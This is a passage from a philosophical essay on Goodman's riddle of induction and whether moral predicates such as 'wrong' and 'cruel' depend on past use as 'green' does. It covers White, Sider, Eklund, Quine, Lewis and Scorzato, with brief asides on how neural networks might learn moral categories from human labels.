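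Morton White, a former Harvard colleague of Quine's, replied by extending Quine's holism, the view that experience tests our beliefs together and not one at a time. When a chemist expects litmus paper to look red and it looks green, she can give up her theory, one of her assumptions about the experiment, or the observation itself. White thought moral reasoning had the same structure. In his example, a woman who has had an abortion reasons from the principle that nobody ought to take a human life, and the premise that a fetus is a human being, to the conclusion that she did something she ought not to have done. But she does not feel that she did wrong, and this conflicts with her conclusion as the unexpected colour conflicts with the chemist's prediction. She can reject the principle, the description of the fetus, or even the logic that connects them.

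White also attacked the standard that "That's outrageous" had failed to meet. Quine admitted that being observational is a matter of degree, and he let small groups of scientists have their own observation sentences. White argued that agreement among most speakers should therefore be enough. He pointed out that a scientist reading an instrument may say "That's green" because of information about wavelengths that most people lack. He also borrowed Goodman's 1952 argument that even "This looks red" can later be corrected in light of other statements. If theory can lead us to withdraw observation reports, moral feelings are not different just because they can be withdrawn too.

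Owen Flanagan, another naturalist, was blunter, calling Quine's division "yet another remnant of positivistic dogma" (quoted in *Of Gibson's Defense of Quinean Ethics*). Flanagan thought "outrageous" was a badly chosen example because it is very general and speakers apply it inconsistently. He proposed a sentence saying that a man is cruel to torture a disabled person, and claimed that it is about as observational as "That's a rabbit". Jay Campbell objected that this sentence combines "That's cruel" with a description of the torture, and that "That's cruel" again depends on background information.

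Sinclair answers Campbell by pointing out that Quine later accepted that no adult observation sentence is completely free of theory. The remaining question is whether any moral sentence is *highly* observational, meaning that we are likely to get it wrong in few situations and that a child can learn much of its use from the relevant stimulation. Sinclair thinks "That's outrageous" fails this test and doubts that "That's cruel" passes, but he accepts that "That's bad" does. He also finds a problem in White's account, which holds that moral beliefs link what we sense to what we feel. If they do, the woman's feeling depends heavily on her other beliefs and cannot be a checkpoint like the colour of litmus paper, although it can still count as one consideration among others.

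"That's bad" is a weaker checkpoint than Sinclair suggests. If parents scold a child whenever anyone writes with the left hand, the child will soon say "That's bad" quickly and reliably on seeing it, and so will every other child in a village with the same custom. The sentence would then count as highly observational, but using it would only repeat the village's standard. Quine wanted a checkpoint to give results that could go against the people doing the checking. Moral reactions sometimes do this, as in White's example, so the test for violation is not empty in ethics. But moral training can remove the reactions that would have conflicted with the standard, whereas a chemist's training doesn't determine whether litmus paper turns red.

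A similar difference affects networks. The true speeds in the video experiment came from a physics simulator, and the researchers could have checked them by another method, but the moral labels in the language model experiment came from human readers. If the same readers label both the training and test examples and share a prejudice, a network can score perfectly by learning that prejudice.

### Thick terms and their predictions

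The choice between "outrageous", "cruel" and "bad" affected the outcome of that dispute. Philosophers call "cruel", "generous" and "tactful" thick terms, because they evaluate conduct and describe it fairly specifically. "Wrong" and "good" are thin terms, which evaluate conduct but describe very little about it.

We use thick terms such as "cruel" to predict what people will do, which makes them much closer to "green" than thin terms such as "wrong" are. If every guard a prisoner has met is cruel, he may conclude that all the guards are cruel, and a guard who treats him gently for months would be a counterexample. If he concluded only that all the guards act wrongly, he would have much less idea what to expect.

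A sceptic can accept all this and say that the prediction relied only on the descriptive part of "cruel". She can describe the guards as men who cause pain when they have no need to, and predict exactly the same behaviour without expressing disapproval. The success of the prediction then supports a psychological claim but not the moral part of the concept. To resist this, a defender of parity has to deny that the descriptive and moral parts can be separated.

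McDowell gave the best-known argument for denying it. He suggested in 1981 that there may be no purely descriptive way to group just the cruel acts together, so that only someone who understands the point of calling acts cruel could see why they belong together. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of moral predicates. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes an illustration from Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget to invite a friend to a party, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. Little thinks we cannot say what unites the cruel acts without using the concept of cruelty. If she is right, the sceptic's description of the guards cannot serve as a general replacement for "cruel".

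This answer may commit a defender of parity to moral particularism. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts cannot be divided into parts is committed to shapelessness, and through it to particularism. Particularists deny that morality consists of principles connecting descriptive features with moral verdicts. For them, breaking a promise may count against one act and in favour of another. In Goodman's terms, they reject the moral overhypothesis that acts of any one descriptive kind are alike in moral status. Acts of promise-breaking would then be less like samples of copper than like the men in a room, where we cannot infer from one man's being a third son that the others are too. Because a single counterexample violates a hypothesis of the form "All A are B", few moral generalizations about descriptive kinds of act would last long enough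 for entrenchment to matter.

Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness leads to particularism, because several looser principles could be true at once. Teasing might be cruel other things being equal, and so might kicking animals, even if the two have nothing else in common. Particularism also allows the prisoner's hypothesis about the guards, since it doesn't say that being a guard makes anyone cruel. But Goodman's rules don't cover claims qualified by "other things being equal". They would need revision to handle much of ethics, though they would also need it to handle "Birds fly" and a good deal of biology.

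### Whether a learnable predicate needs a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that moral predicates can't be shapeless, because people learn them. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their reasoning:

1. We learn a word such as "game" or "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. Afterwards we can apply it correctly to cases we have never met.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common and that we have latched onto it.

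The feature that the cases share may be complicated. Wittgenstein observed that no single feature runs through all games, and that some resemble each other in one way and some in another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games could still share the disjunctive feature of having *F*₁ or *F*₂ or *F*₃. They add that we apply a predicate because of how things are, so if right acts had nothing in common at the descriptive level, we would be responding to "a mess", and it would be incredible that we apply the word "right" so consistently.

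Tsu offers several other explanations of our competence. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people took less time to recognize robins as birds than to recognize penguins as birds, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature all birds share. Work on default reasoning suggests that knowing a concept partly means knowing rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". McDowell could say that the unity comes from our shared responses. In Tsu's example, a Chinese observer recognizes filial piety when a grown man in colourful clothes dances for his aged parents. A foreigner might see the dance many times, notice what the performances have in common, and still not understand why it is pious.

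Tsu also uses "grue" itself as an example, since a person can follow the rule for "grue" with perfect consistency even though grue things have different colours. A more ordinary example is "jade", which people apply to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions. Consistent use therefore doesn't require the kind of similarity that Jackson, Pettit and Smith want, unless they first explain how to measure similarity.

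They could reply that "grue" does have a pattern, which is the combination of colour and date that Putnam's imaginary detector responds to. But if every learnable predicate has a pattern in this sense, then "grong" has one too. Learnability might show that "cruel" follows some rule at the descriptive level, but it can't show that we should project that rule.

How far a learner can get without sharing human values depends on which version of shapelessness is true. Väyrynen distinguishes a weaker version, on which the *meaning* of a moral term doesn't include a descriptive rule for applying it, from a stronger one, on which no descriptive similarity unites the things the term applies to, not even one that moral inquiry might discover. A hedonist who thinks that all and only pleasant things are good in themselves could accept the weaker version and reject the stronger. Väyrynen finds no direct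 argument for the stronger version in the literature, and notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it.

If only the weaker version is true, a network could not derive "cruel" from a dictionary of descriptive words, but it might learn a descriptive pattern from enough examples. On the stronger version there is no such pattern, and the network would have to learn how people respond to acts. Language models can learn a great deal about those responses, because human writing is full of words like "cruel" and "unkind". Their success on new moral cases therefore doesn't refute McDowell. A better test would describe all cases without evaluative words, label only the training cases, and include new cases of cruelty unlike any in training. Success would be some evidence of a descriptive pattern, though failure might only mean that the network was too weak.

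The pattern might also be too long for anyone to read. Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks to classify moral cases, and in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) he used them to question Dancy's suggestion that such networks show how someone could classify cases without principles. Guarini distinguishes standards short enough for us to reason with from those that are too long. He estimates that the 200 million lines of code in one operating system would fill about 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes, yet computers run it easily. A network could likewise follow a moral standard that no human could state. Many philosophers would deny that such a standard is a moral principle, because it would contain too many irrelevant details to explain why anything is wrong.

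Shapelessness doesn't separate morality from science as a whole, either. Väyrynen argues that many non-evaluative terms are equally hard to replace. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "painful" that avoids the notion of pain. Biologists classify the structures of the body in ways that need not match any grouping of genes, since removing a gene sometimes has no effect on how a structure develops. On this evidence, the terms of psychology and biology are better companions for "cruel" than those of fundamental physics, because a physicist can specify an electron by its mass and charge.

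### Entrenched and unjust categories

If past use makes a predicate right, it ought to do so even for predicates we now think people should never have relied on. For centuries, English law classed children born outside marriage as illegitimate and did not let them inherit as other children did. People also generalized about them, for instance expecting them to turn out dishonest. So "illegitimate" was a well-entrenched predicate.

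Goodman's rules could not have condemned the law that denied illegitimate children an equal claim to inherit. A reformer who proposed that all children have an equal claim would have found her hypothesis already violated by the verdicts of the time, since judges had ruled in many cases that illegitimate children had no such claim. Her hypothesis would therefore have been eliminated before entrenchment was compared, even though "child" is at least as well entrenched as "illegitimate child". She could have replied that the verdicts were mistaken, citing the widely held view that nobody should suffer for what someone else did. That is a good argument, but it uses one entrenched moral belief against another, and the rules don't determine which verdicts to withdraw. In a community whose moral beliefs were all consistent with the law, she would have had no such belief to cite.

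Failed predictions can only partly explain why the predicate "illegitimate" lost its standing. One honest illegitimate child refutes "All illegitimate children are dishonest", but the predicate keeps its record of past projections. Other predictions may have succeeded because the law used the category. Children who cannot inherit are more likely to be poor, so a prediction that illegitimate children would be poor had a good chance of being right. More importantly, accurate predictions would not have made the law fair. Its critics could have accepted every statistic about these children and still objected to how the law treated them.

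Scientists have also abandoned entrenched categories, which gives a defender of parity a reply. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and they used the idea in many explanations and predictions. They gave it up after finding that metals gain weight when they burn, which combination with oxygen explains better. Perhaps, then, we should not be troubled that people abandoned "illegitimate" despite its long use.

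People rejected both "contains phlogiston" and "illegitimate" despite their records of past use, so neither science nor ethics treats entrenchment as final. The comparison is limited, though, because nothing ever contained phlogiston, whereas there really were children whose parents had not married. A closer parallel is the old practice of counting whales as fish. Whales do live in the sea, but grouping them with fish supported fewer good predictions than grouping them with other mammals, which breathe air and feed their young on milk. Biologists could discover this by examining whales. The objection to "illegitimate" was that it made children suffer for something they had not done, and nobody could establish that this was unfair just by examining more children.

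White would say that this exaggerates the difference, since scientists also revise some beliefs in the light of others. But a biologist who still classed whales as fish would eventually have to explain why they have lungs, while someone who sees nothing unfair in a law that punishes children for their parents' conduct would face no comparable surprise. Other people's protests may change his mind, but he can also dismiss them by the same standard that led him to support the law.

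*The Effects of Goodman’s Nominalist Constructionalism on his Epistemology* reads Goodman as holding that social practices determine our inductive practices, and that people acting together can change them. On this reading, his theory allows for reform, but it doesn't explain why abolishing the category of illegitimacy was an improvement rather than just a change. A society that brought the category back would in time entrench it again.

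A network trained on old court records would have the same difficulty. It would quickly learn to use "illegitimate" to predict who inherited, and its predictions would be accurate because judges had applied the rule. Its training error would measure how well it predicted their decisions, not whether the decisions were just. To make it avoid the category, its developers would have to add examples or instructions that reflected a different moral view.

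### How much of the parity premise survives

One can defend the claim that physical and moral predicates depend on past use in the same way if it concerns only the choice among hypotheses that have passed Goodman's tests. In both domains the examined cases fit countless rival predicates, and if Goodman is right about emeralds, past use favours "wrong" over "grong" as strongly as it favours "green" over "grue".

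Thin moral terms such as "wrong" depend more on entrenchment than physical predicates do. Observation can eliminate a hypothesis about emeralds even when everyone expects it to hold, but hypotheses about wrongness are tested largely against judgments that people's existing standards have already shaped. Thick terms such as "cruel" fall in between. "Cruel" yields predictions that can fail, much as "painful" does, but their success supports the moral part of the concept only if that part cannot be separated from the descriptive part.

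The third premise of the argument from entrenchment should therefore be that physical and moral predicates both need past use to defeat rivals like "grue", but that moral predicates, especially thin ones, have less other support.

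## Whether a category that depends on us makes the facts depend on us

If Goodman is right that "green" is fit for projection only because people have projected it so often, one might infer that the greenness of emeralds depends partly on us, and that the wrongness of cruelty does too. A quick reply blocks this inference for emeralds and seems to work just as well for cruelty. But the reply may prove too much, because it also works for questions that hardly anyone regards as objective.

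### Green emeralds in a grue-speaking world

If everyone had always projected "grue" and never "green", emeralds would still have been green. Their colour comes from traces of metals such as chromium, which people's habits of speech do not affect. Grue-speakers who expected a blue emerald on the day after *t* would have been surprised.

Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, makes the same kind of point about cats. If we had used the word "cat" to mean ostrich, cats would still have had four legs. The sentence "Cats have four legs" would have been false, but only because it would have been about ostriches. We describe imaginary situations using our words with their actual meanings, even if the people in those situations use them differently. Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, applies this to "E = mc²". If everyone swapped the meanings of "2" and "3", the formula would express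 something false, but nobody concludes that the laws of physics depend on our numerals. The meaning of a sentence always depends on its speakers, but whether what it now means is true is a separate question.

This counterfactual reply protects the objectivity of the truth that emeralds are green, but not that of the category "green", whose standing still depends on use as much as Goodman said it did.

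### The same reply for "wrong"

If people had always projected "grong", the date-dependent rival of "wrong", torture would still have been wrong in our sense of the word. In 1992, Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton discussed a theory that supports this reply. According to the theory, a community's attitudes determine which natural property its word "good" refers to, and its speakers use the word for that property even when they describe people with different attitudes.

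Sharon Street objected that such a theory isn't really realist, because a community whose attitudes picked out another property would not be making a mistake. The two communities would merely be talking about different properties. Williamson replied that the same is true of "water". Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants make no mistake when they call that liquid "water", but it doesn't follow that the composition of our water depends on us.

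Williamson accepts that "good" might be parochial, picking out something of only local interest. But a parochial property need not depend on anyone's mind. If a leopard catches an impala, that is good for the leopard and bad for the impala, and what nourishes a leopard doesn't depend on what anybody thinks.

This protects morality as easily as physics, provided that moral words work in the right way. Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World*, describes three simple theories of "beautiful" that show what the condition involves. Calling a mountain beautiful might be:

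- expressing a positive attitude to it, without stating anything;
- stating that one has that attitude;
- stating that the mountain has a certain physical property, which the word stands for because the speaker's community admires things that have it.

On the last theory, mountains would have been beautiful even if no humans had existed. On the middle theory, the speaker's statement would have been false if she had not admired the mountain. If "wrong" works like that, the counterfactual reply fails for morality. Expressivists, who hold something like the first theory about moral words, can still give the reply, because they can disapprove of torture in an imagined world even if everyone in that world approves of it.

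### Appletinis

Sider thinks this kind of mind-independence is too easy to come by. He borrows Karen Bennett's example of bars that serve sour apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass and call it a martini. Purists say this "appletini" is not a martini. Suppose linguists study usage and find that "martini" now means any alcoholic drink in a V-shaped glass. Then appletinis are martinis, and they would have been martinis even if everyone had talked like the purists, just as cats would still have had four legs. Yet whether to count an appletini as a martini seems like an arbitrary decision rather than a discovery.

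Sider compares such cases to a light shining through a round hole in a sheet of paper onto a table. The lit part of the table is round, and that part would have been round even if the hole had been square. A square hole would have lit a different part, though, and only the shape of the hole makes the round part special. Sider (2013), in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, makes the same point about "Europe". The word may just name a physical region, but history and politics explain why it names that region and not a slightly different one.

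The same could be true of morality. Sider describes a view on which society needed some norms, had several sets that would have served equally well, and settled on one more or less arbitrarily. Someone who holds this view can give the full counterfactual reply, that murder would still have been wrong if society had chosen differently, and still think morality is much less objective than a realist does.

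### Candidate meanings

Sider therefore looks at the sentence that states a fact, and at what else that sentence could have meant. In outline, his test for whether a true sentence is objective has three steps:

1. Find the candidate meanings of its words. A meaning is a candidate if a community could have given it to the word and still used the word for the same semantic job.
2. Discard any candidate that is less natural than the actual meaning.
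3. Check whether the sentence would be false under any candidate that remains. If it would be, it isn't objective.

The first step is necessary because any word could have meant anything. "Electron" could have meant flying pig, and if that possibility counted against objectivity, no sentence would be objective. "Martini" could have excluded appletinis and still done its job as the name of a kind of cocktail, which it could not have done if it had meant cow.

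Sider explains the second step by imagining that Mars contains exactly one atom of lithium and that "lithium-minus" applies to all lithium except that atom. A community that used "lithium" to mean lithium-minus would hardly differ from ours, so lithium-minus is a candidate meaning. "There is lithium on Mars" is true under the actual meaning and false under this one. But whether Mars contains lithium is surely objective. Sider's explanation is that lithium-minus matches the real divisions in nature far worse than lithium does.

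A sentence can pass the test even if its words could easily have had different meanings. Sider drank no alcohol on the first day of 2011, so "Sider had no martini that day" is true whether we define "martini" narrowly or broadly. Two sentences that express the same proposition can also get different results. If the purists are right about English, "martini" means a drink of gin or vodka with vermouth. "Appletinis are not martinis" then fails the test, because "martini" could easily have had a wider meaning. It passes if we replace "martinis" with "drinks of gin or vodka with vermouth", since no candidate meaning of those words would make it false. The test therefore concerns our choice of words, and a sentence can fail it even though the fact it states does not depend on us.

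### Emeralds and electrons

"Emeralds are green" stays true under most changes to the meaning of "green". If we had drawn the line between green and blue in a slightly different place, some turquoise stones would have been classified differently, but typical emeralds would not. The difficult case is "grue". Before *t*, a community that used the word "green" for grue things would sort and describe examined stones just as we do, so grue is plausibly a candidate meaning. If unexamined emeralds are green, "All emeralds are green" would be false under that meaning. The sentence about emeralds therefore passes the test only if grue is less natural than green.

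A follower of Goodman's stronger claim can appeal only to past use, and Sider insists that we can't discard a rival merely because it isn't ours. He illustrates this with P. F. Strawson's answer to Hume, that relying on induction is part of what we mean by "reasonable". People who took each black raven as evidence that the next one won't be black could equally say that their method is part of what *they* mean by "reasonable". Appealing to past use has the same weakness, since grue-speakers would have their own record of past use.

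If nothing is more natural than anything else, we can't discard lithium-minus either, and "There is lithium on Mars" fails the test. Physics would then do no better than morality, but only because almost no sentence about the world would pass. If some properties are more natural than others, physics can pass, though not because of past use. This leaves open whether realists can explain why natural properties deserve this authority, as Dasgupta demands.

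We call the electron's charge negative because of how Benjamin Franklin labelled the two kinds of electric charge in the eighteenth century. The opposite labelling would have been just as natural and useful, and "Electrons are negatively charged" would have been false under it. This is a problem even for a realist like Sider, who holds that the words of physics have no equally natural rivals that would do the same job. One could reply that "negative" partly means "of the kind electrons have", which would rule out the swap. In any case, the problem disappears if we say that electrons repel one another, because this is true whichever label they get.

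### Cruelty and the rivals of "wrong"

A realist can discard "grong" on the same ground as "grue", but "wrong" also has rivals that are not contrived. In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" to praise, criticize and decide, as we do. In their thought experiment, our use of the words follows the consequences of acts, while Twin Earthlings' use follows duties. Freiman (2014) explains in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* that Horgan and Timmons attribute this difference to temperament, since Twin Earthlings feel guilt more intensely than we do and sympathy less.

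For illustration, let "wrong" mean "failing to maximize happiness" on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, let it mean "breaking Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow". Roughly, and on common readings of Kant, the results are:

| | Earth's meaning | Twin Earth's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Torturing a stranger for fun is wrong" | True | True |
| "Killing one person to save five is wrong" | False | True |

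Sider thinks it likely that neither property is less natural than the other. If both are also candidates, the sentence about killing one person isn't objective, and he would accept that result. The sentence about torture passes the test for these two meanings, and Sider suggests that perhaps no acceptable rival meaning of "right" makes it right to torture vast numbers of innocent people for pleasure. So the test may give different results for different moral sentences.

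"Cruelty is wrong" resembles the sentence about torture, but if "cruel" is partly a moral word, its meaning may shift along with that of "wrong". A community might condemn everything it calls cruel but call very little cruel. The sentence would then be true in both communities without showing that they agree about any particular act.

### What a moral word is for

Whether Earth's "wrong" and Twin Earth's are candidates for each other depends on what the word is used for. Freiman contrasts moral words with "water". A visitor from Earth who insists that the liquid on Twin Earth is H₂O will drop the claim when she learns that people there use "water" for XYZ. But a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who thinks people should maximize happiness will keep her view even after she learns which property people there use "right" for, and will say that they are mistaken about what is right. This suggests that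 people use "right" to guide and criticize conduct, not to name whatever property local usage picks out.

Matti Eklund calls this kind of job a word's normative role. McPherson, reviewing Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, gives settling deliberation and criticizing people for what they do as possible parts of this role. If that is the whole role, a great many properties could fill it, including horrible ones, because a community could guide itself by almost anything.

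Others think that the role, or something close to it, allows only one property. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) derives the stable reference of "wrong" from a theory of interpretation and substantive normative assumptions, which someone who doubts our norms may not grant. Freiman gives an Aristotelian account in which "good" works like "big". A big ant is big for an ant, and a morally good person is good as a human being, by standards that human nature supplies. If the people of Moral Twin Earth are human in the relevant respects, their "good" and ours pick out the same property. Freiman claims only that this theory survives the thought experiment, and leaves open whether it fails for other reasons.

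The test needs adapting for a neural network, because a learned concept is a pattern rather than a sentence. We can replace the truth of the sentence with the network's classification of a case, and the candidate meanings with other classes that would do the same job. The result depends on what that job is. If it is to reproduce the judgments of human labellers, the labels rule out classes that don't match them, and the classification can be objectively correct as a prediction of what those people would say. If a developer uses the same pattern to decide which requests an assistant should refuse, its job is closer to that of "wrong". A pattern that tracks consequences and a pattern that tracks duties could both do that job, but they would classify some requests differently.

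A researcher could check part of this by training many networks on the same labels from different starting points and comparing how they classify new cases. If the networks disagreed, that would show that rival concepts fit the labels, as happened with the networks that learned different rules for brackets. Agreement would prove less, since all the networks would have learned from the same labellers.

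### "Ought" and its twin

Suppose there are rival moral concepts with the same role. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, describes a community that guides itself by what it "ought*" to do. We ought to do one thing and ought* to do another. We can say that we ought to follow "ought", but the other community can say, just as truly, that one ought* to follow "ought*". If we cite our reasons, they can cite their reasons*. Each side knows the truths it states and is not mistaken about the other's.

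This is no problem for what Eklund calls mere realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of our minds, because facts about what we ought to do can exist alongside facts about what we ought* to do. It is a problem for "ardent" realists, who want reality itself to favour some actions over others and so need our concepts to be privileged. If "privileged" is normative, the other community's concepts can be privileged*. If it is descriptive, we can still ask why that description should guide anyone.

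The ardent realist could deny that there are such rivals by arguing that a normative role allows only one property. Eklund replies that a community might have concepts with somewhat different roles, and we could still wonder which system to use. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that tying the role to one property would not help secure ardent realism, and that ardent realists can answer the challenge in another way.

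Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, puts the problem in practical terms. He accepts Williamson's view that many moral claims are mind-independent truths which we know. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that we "ought-twin" not to. Someone who knows both facts still has to decide whether to kill, and learning which property the English word "ought" stands for won't help her decide.

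One reply is that our moral properties are the more natural ones. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Eklund's book, in which two communities apply "tasty" to different foods. One community's word matches a more natural property, because all the food its members like contains a certain chemical element, but that doesn't give them better taste. Similarly, the greater naturalness of one meaning might make "Killing one to save five is wrong" objective by the second step of Sider's test, without giving anyone who prefers the rival concept a reason to abandon it.

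Another reply is that there is no gap, because knowing what one ought to do just is having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it describes a factual relation, that relation has a counterpart too, as ought has ought*. If it expresses a commitment, then a decision ends the deliberation, not further knowledge. But it isn't clear that the remaining question is always a real one. Eklund is tempted by the view that once we know what we ought and ought* to do, there is no further fact to find. We would still have to decide, but our decision could be incorrect only by the standard of one concept or the other.

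### Why the threat is greater for morality

The counterfactual reply works for both science and morality, as long as moral words are not disguised reports of the speaker's attitudes. The dependence of our categories on past use therefore gives no reason to think that truths about emeralds, electrons or cruelty depend on our point of view, though it does threaten the objectivity of the categories we use to state them.

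Clarke-Doane intends his argument to cover every kind of "ought", including the "ought" of belief. We ought to expect the next emerald to be green, and presumably ought-twin to expect it to be blue. Induction, which Dogramaci used as morality's companion, therefore has the same problem as morality. But physics describes electrons, not what anyone ought to believe about them.

If people knew the colour of every emerald, past and future, they could state these facts using either "green" or "grue" and would have no prediction left to disagree about. Full knowledge would not remove the conflict between "ought" and its twin. Two communities could agree about every consequence of killing one person to save five, and about what each of their moral words picks out, and one would still kill while the other refused.

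The threat also affects some moral claims more than others. Moralities of consequences and of duties both condemn torturing a stranger for fun, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether it is wrong, but it does affect whether one may kill one person to save five. A critic could describe a community that doesn't apply "wrong" even to such torture, and a realist could answer that their word no longer functions as a moral word. That reply may preserve the objectivity of our sentence about torture by Sider's test, but it would not give the torturers a reason to adopt our word.

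## Realist replies: natural kinds behind the entrenched predicates

Goodman held that categories are right because people entrenched them, and realists about natural kinds reverse this explanation. They hold that people kept projecting "green" because green things really are alike, so the predicate's long record of projection is only a sign that it was a good one. They therefore reject premise 1 of the argument from entrenchment. But they then have to explain why predictions with "green" succeeded, and their explanation does little to answer Goodman if a grue-speaker can give the same one with "grue" in place of "green".

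### Innate similarity and natural selection

W. V. Quine's 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" explains the success by evolution. He first notes that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The reward can't have taught the animal that the ellipse is more like the circle, so it must already have treated them as alike. Quine concludes, in a passage quoted in the article *Natural kind*, that without "some such prior spacing of qualities" we could never acquire a habit, because all stimuli would be equally alike.

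Quine thought natural selection had shaped this sense of similarity. He wrote that creatures that are always wrong in their inductions "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing ..." (Quotewise). People then improve on their inherited standards, moving from an "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" towards standards that depend on scientific theory (Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Chemists, for example, class diamond with graphite although the two look nothing alike. Quine thought that colour had helped our ancestors find food but doesn't mark out kinds that matter to physics.

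To see how much selection explains, imagine foragers on an island where a certain green berry is always poisonous. Some are born expecting every such berry to be poisonous. Others are born with a switch that makes them expect the berries to be poisonous until a certain year, which varies from forager to forager, and harmless from then on. When that year comes, they eat the berries and die. By the end of year 1,000, selection has removed everyone whose switch year has passed. But foragers whose switch is set for year 1,001 are still alive, because they have made exactly the same predictions as foragers with no switch. A grue-speaker can therefore give the same explanation of past success as Quine.

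Quine could reply that real animals are very unlikely to have such a switch, since their nervous systems would have to count the years for a purpose that has never yet been useful. A biologist would consider this a good reason. Quine was also unmoved by the charge of using induction to defend induction, because he thought philosophers have no standpoint outside science. But the biological reason comes from facts about how bodies and clocks work, which the grue-speaker would also have to rewrite, and past survival alone doesn't supply it.

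Quine's account also gives physical concepts an advantage over moral ones. Expecting certain berries to be poisonous helped foragers because the berries were poisonous. Caring for their children would have helped them whether or not there were any moral truths, which is why Street and Gibbard thought evolution was a problem for moral realism. So someone who trusts "green" for Quine's reason needs a different reason to trust "wrong".

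### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis looked for the difference between green and grue in the properties themselves. From the early 1980s he argued that a small number of perfectly natural properties account for the objective resemblances and causal powers of things. There are "only just enough of them to characterize things completely and without redundancy", as Sider quotes him. Mass and charge are plausible examples. Green isn't perfectly natural, but Lewis allowed degrees of naturalness, and one can define green in terms of basic physical properties much more briefly than grue.

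On this view, predictions with "green" succeeded because they followed a law. Roughly, Lewis took laws to be the simple and informative generalizations that best describe the whole world in terms of natural properties. Chromium in an emerald absorbs some wavelengths of light and not others, and no law about chromium mentions the date when someone first examines a stone.

Natural properties could also settle which class past speakers were projecting, the question that Dorst raised against Goodman. Lewis used them to answer a similar puzzle from Hilary Putnam. Suppose the only constraint on what our words refer to is that certain sentences we accept must be true. "All cows are mammals" is then true even if "cow" refers to jelly beans, as long as "mammal" refers to a class that includes all jelly beans. Putnam could make almost any consistent theory true by reinterpreting its words in this way.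 Whenever someone proposed a further constraint, he replied that it was "just more theory", another sentence to reinterpret. Lewis answered that words have to refer to reasonably natural properties, whether or not anyone states this as part of a theory. If so, past speakers used "green" to refer to green things, because the class of green things is much more natural than the class of grue things, though both fit past usage equally well.

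Realists can also explain how an entrenched category could be wrong from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that scientists regarded phlogisticated air as a kind until Antoine Lavoisier transformed chemistry. On Lewis's view, scientists' past use of the category never made it a natural kind.

The grue-speaker can't copy this explanation just by changing a word, because Lewis denies that grue is natural. But she can invent the word "gratural" for properties that stand to natural properties as grue stands to green. She can then truly say that her predictions follow the simplest generalizations about gratural properties. Nothing so far explains why anyone should prefer natural properties to gratural ones, a weakness that Dasgupta later attacked.

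### Scorzato's solution from measurement

Scorzato's recent solution uses neither entrenchment nor a general theory of natural kinds. He doubts that anyone can say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except by pointing out that it appears in our best theories. He starts instead from direct measurement. A single measurement of a room's temperature might give 20 degrees, give or take one. It can't give "either about 20 or about 30", although combining several measurements might. Scorzato therefore requires every direct measurement to give a central value surrounded by an unbroken range of error. In several dimensions the range has to be convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points.

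Now suppose a jeweller first examines an emerald at about midnight, the cutoff in the definition of "grue". She measures a narrow range of green wavelengths and a short range of times around midnight, which together form one unbroken region. In grue-like terms, the region splits in two, because the stone is grue if she looked just before midnight and bleen if she looked just after. She could report one large region that covers both pieces, but her measurement would then be less precise.

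The problem continues long after midnight, the cutoff time in the definition of "grue". A dealer with a box of green emeralds can see what colour they are, but can't tell which are grue without a record of when each stone was first examined.

A grue-speaker could try to close the gap by rearranging her scale so that the two pieces lie side by side, but this would be our colour scale under other names. Or she could claim that instruments really respond to grue and that our readings are the broken ones. She would then have to redescribe every colorimeter and clock, which brings back the perfect symmetry that Norton doubted. Scorzato's first version, dated July 2025, attributed the asymmetry partly to measuring grue requiring more than a colorimeter. But a grue-speaker can equally say that measuring green requires more than a grue-detector. The revised version drops the point about colorimeters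 and relies on the broken region.

Convexity alone doesn't solve the riddle, because someone can state an absurd theory, such as a crude law followed by a long list of exceptions, in ordinary terms. Scorzato excludes these theories by their complexity, but a physicist can make any theory look as simple as possible by defining a quantity Ξ so that the equation Ξ = 0 expresses all its assumptions. Scorzato replies that Ξ = 0 isn't the same theory unless people can measure everything as precisely in the new terms as in the old. He defines a theory's epistemic complexity as the length of its shortest formulation among those that are equivalent both logically and in what they let us measure. He rules out a theory if some rival is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and clearly better in one of the two respects.

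His illustration is a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its supporters say that people rarely lie, except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always lie. They can hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone who makes no such claim and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use this concept throughout science, they would have to ask the participants in every survey whether they had lived in Bielefeld, and nobody has collected this information.

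Scorzato finds some truth in Goodman's theory, because past theories influenced which facts people recorded, but he rejects the rest. He asks how to count past uses, and whether thousands of quick experiments at home outweigh one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. He also argues that entrenchment would favour an old theory full of special corrections over a simple and accurate new one.

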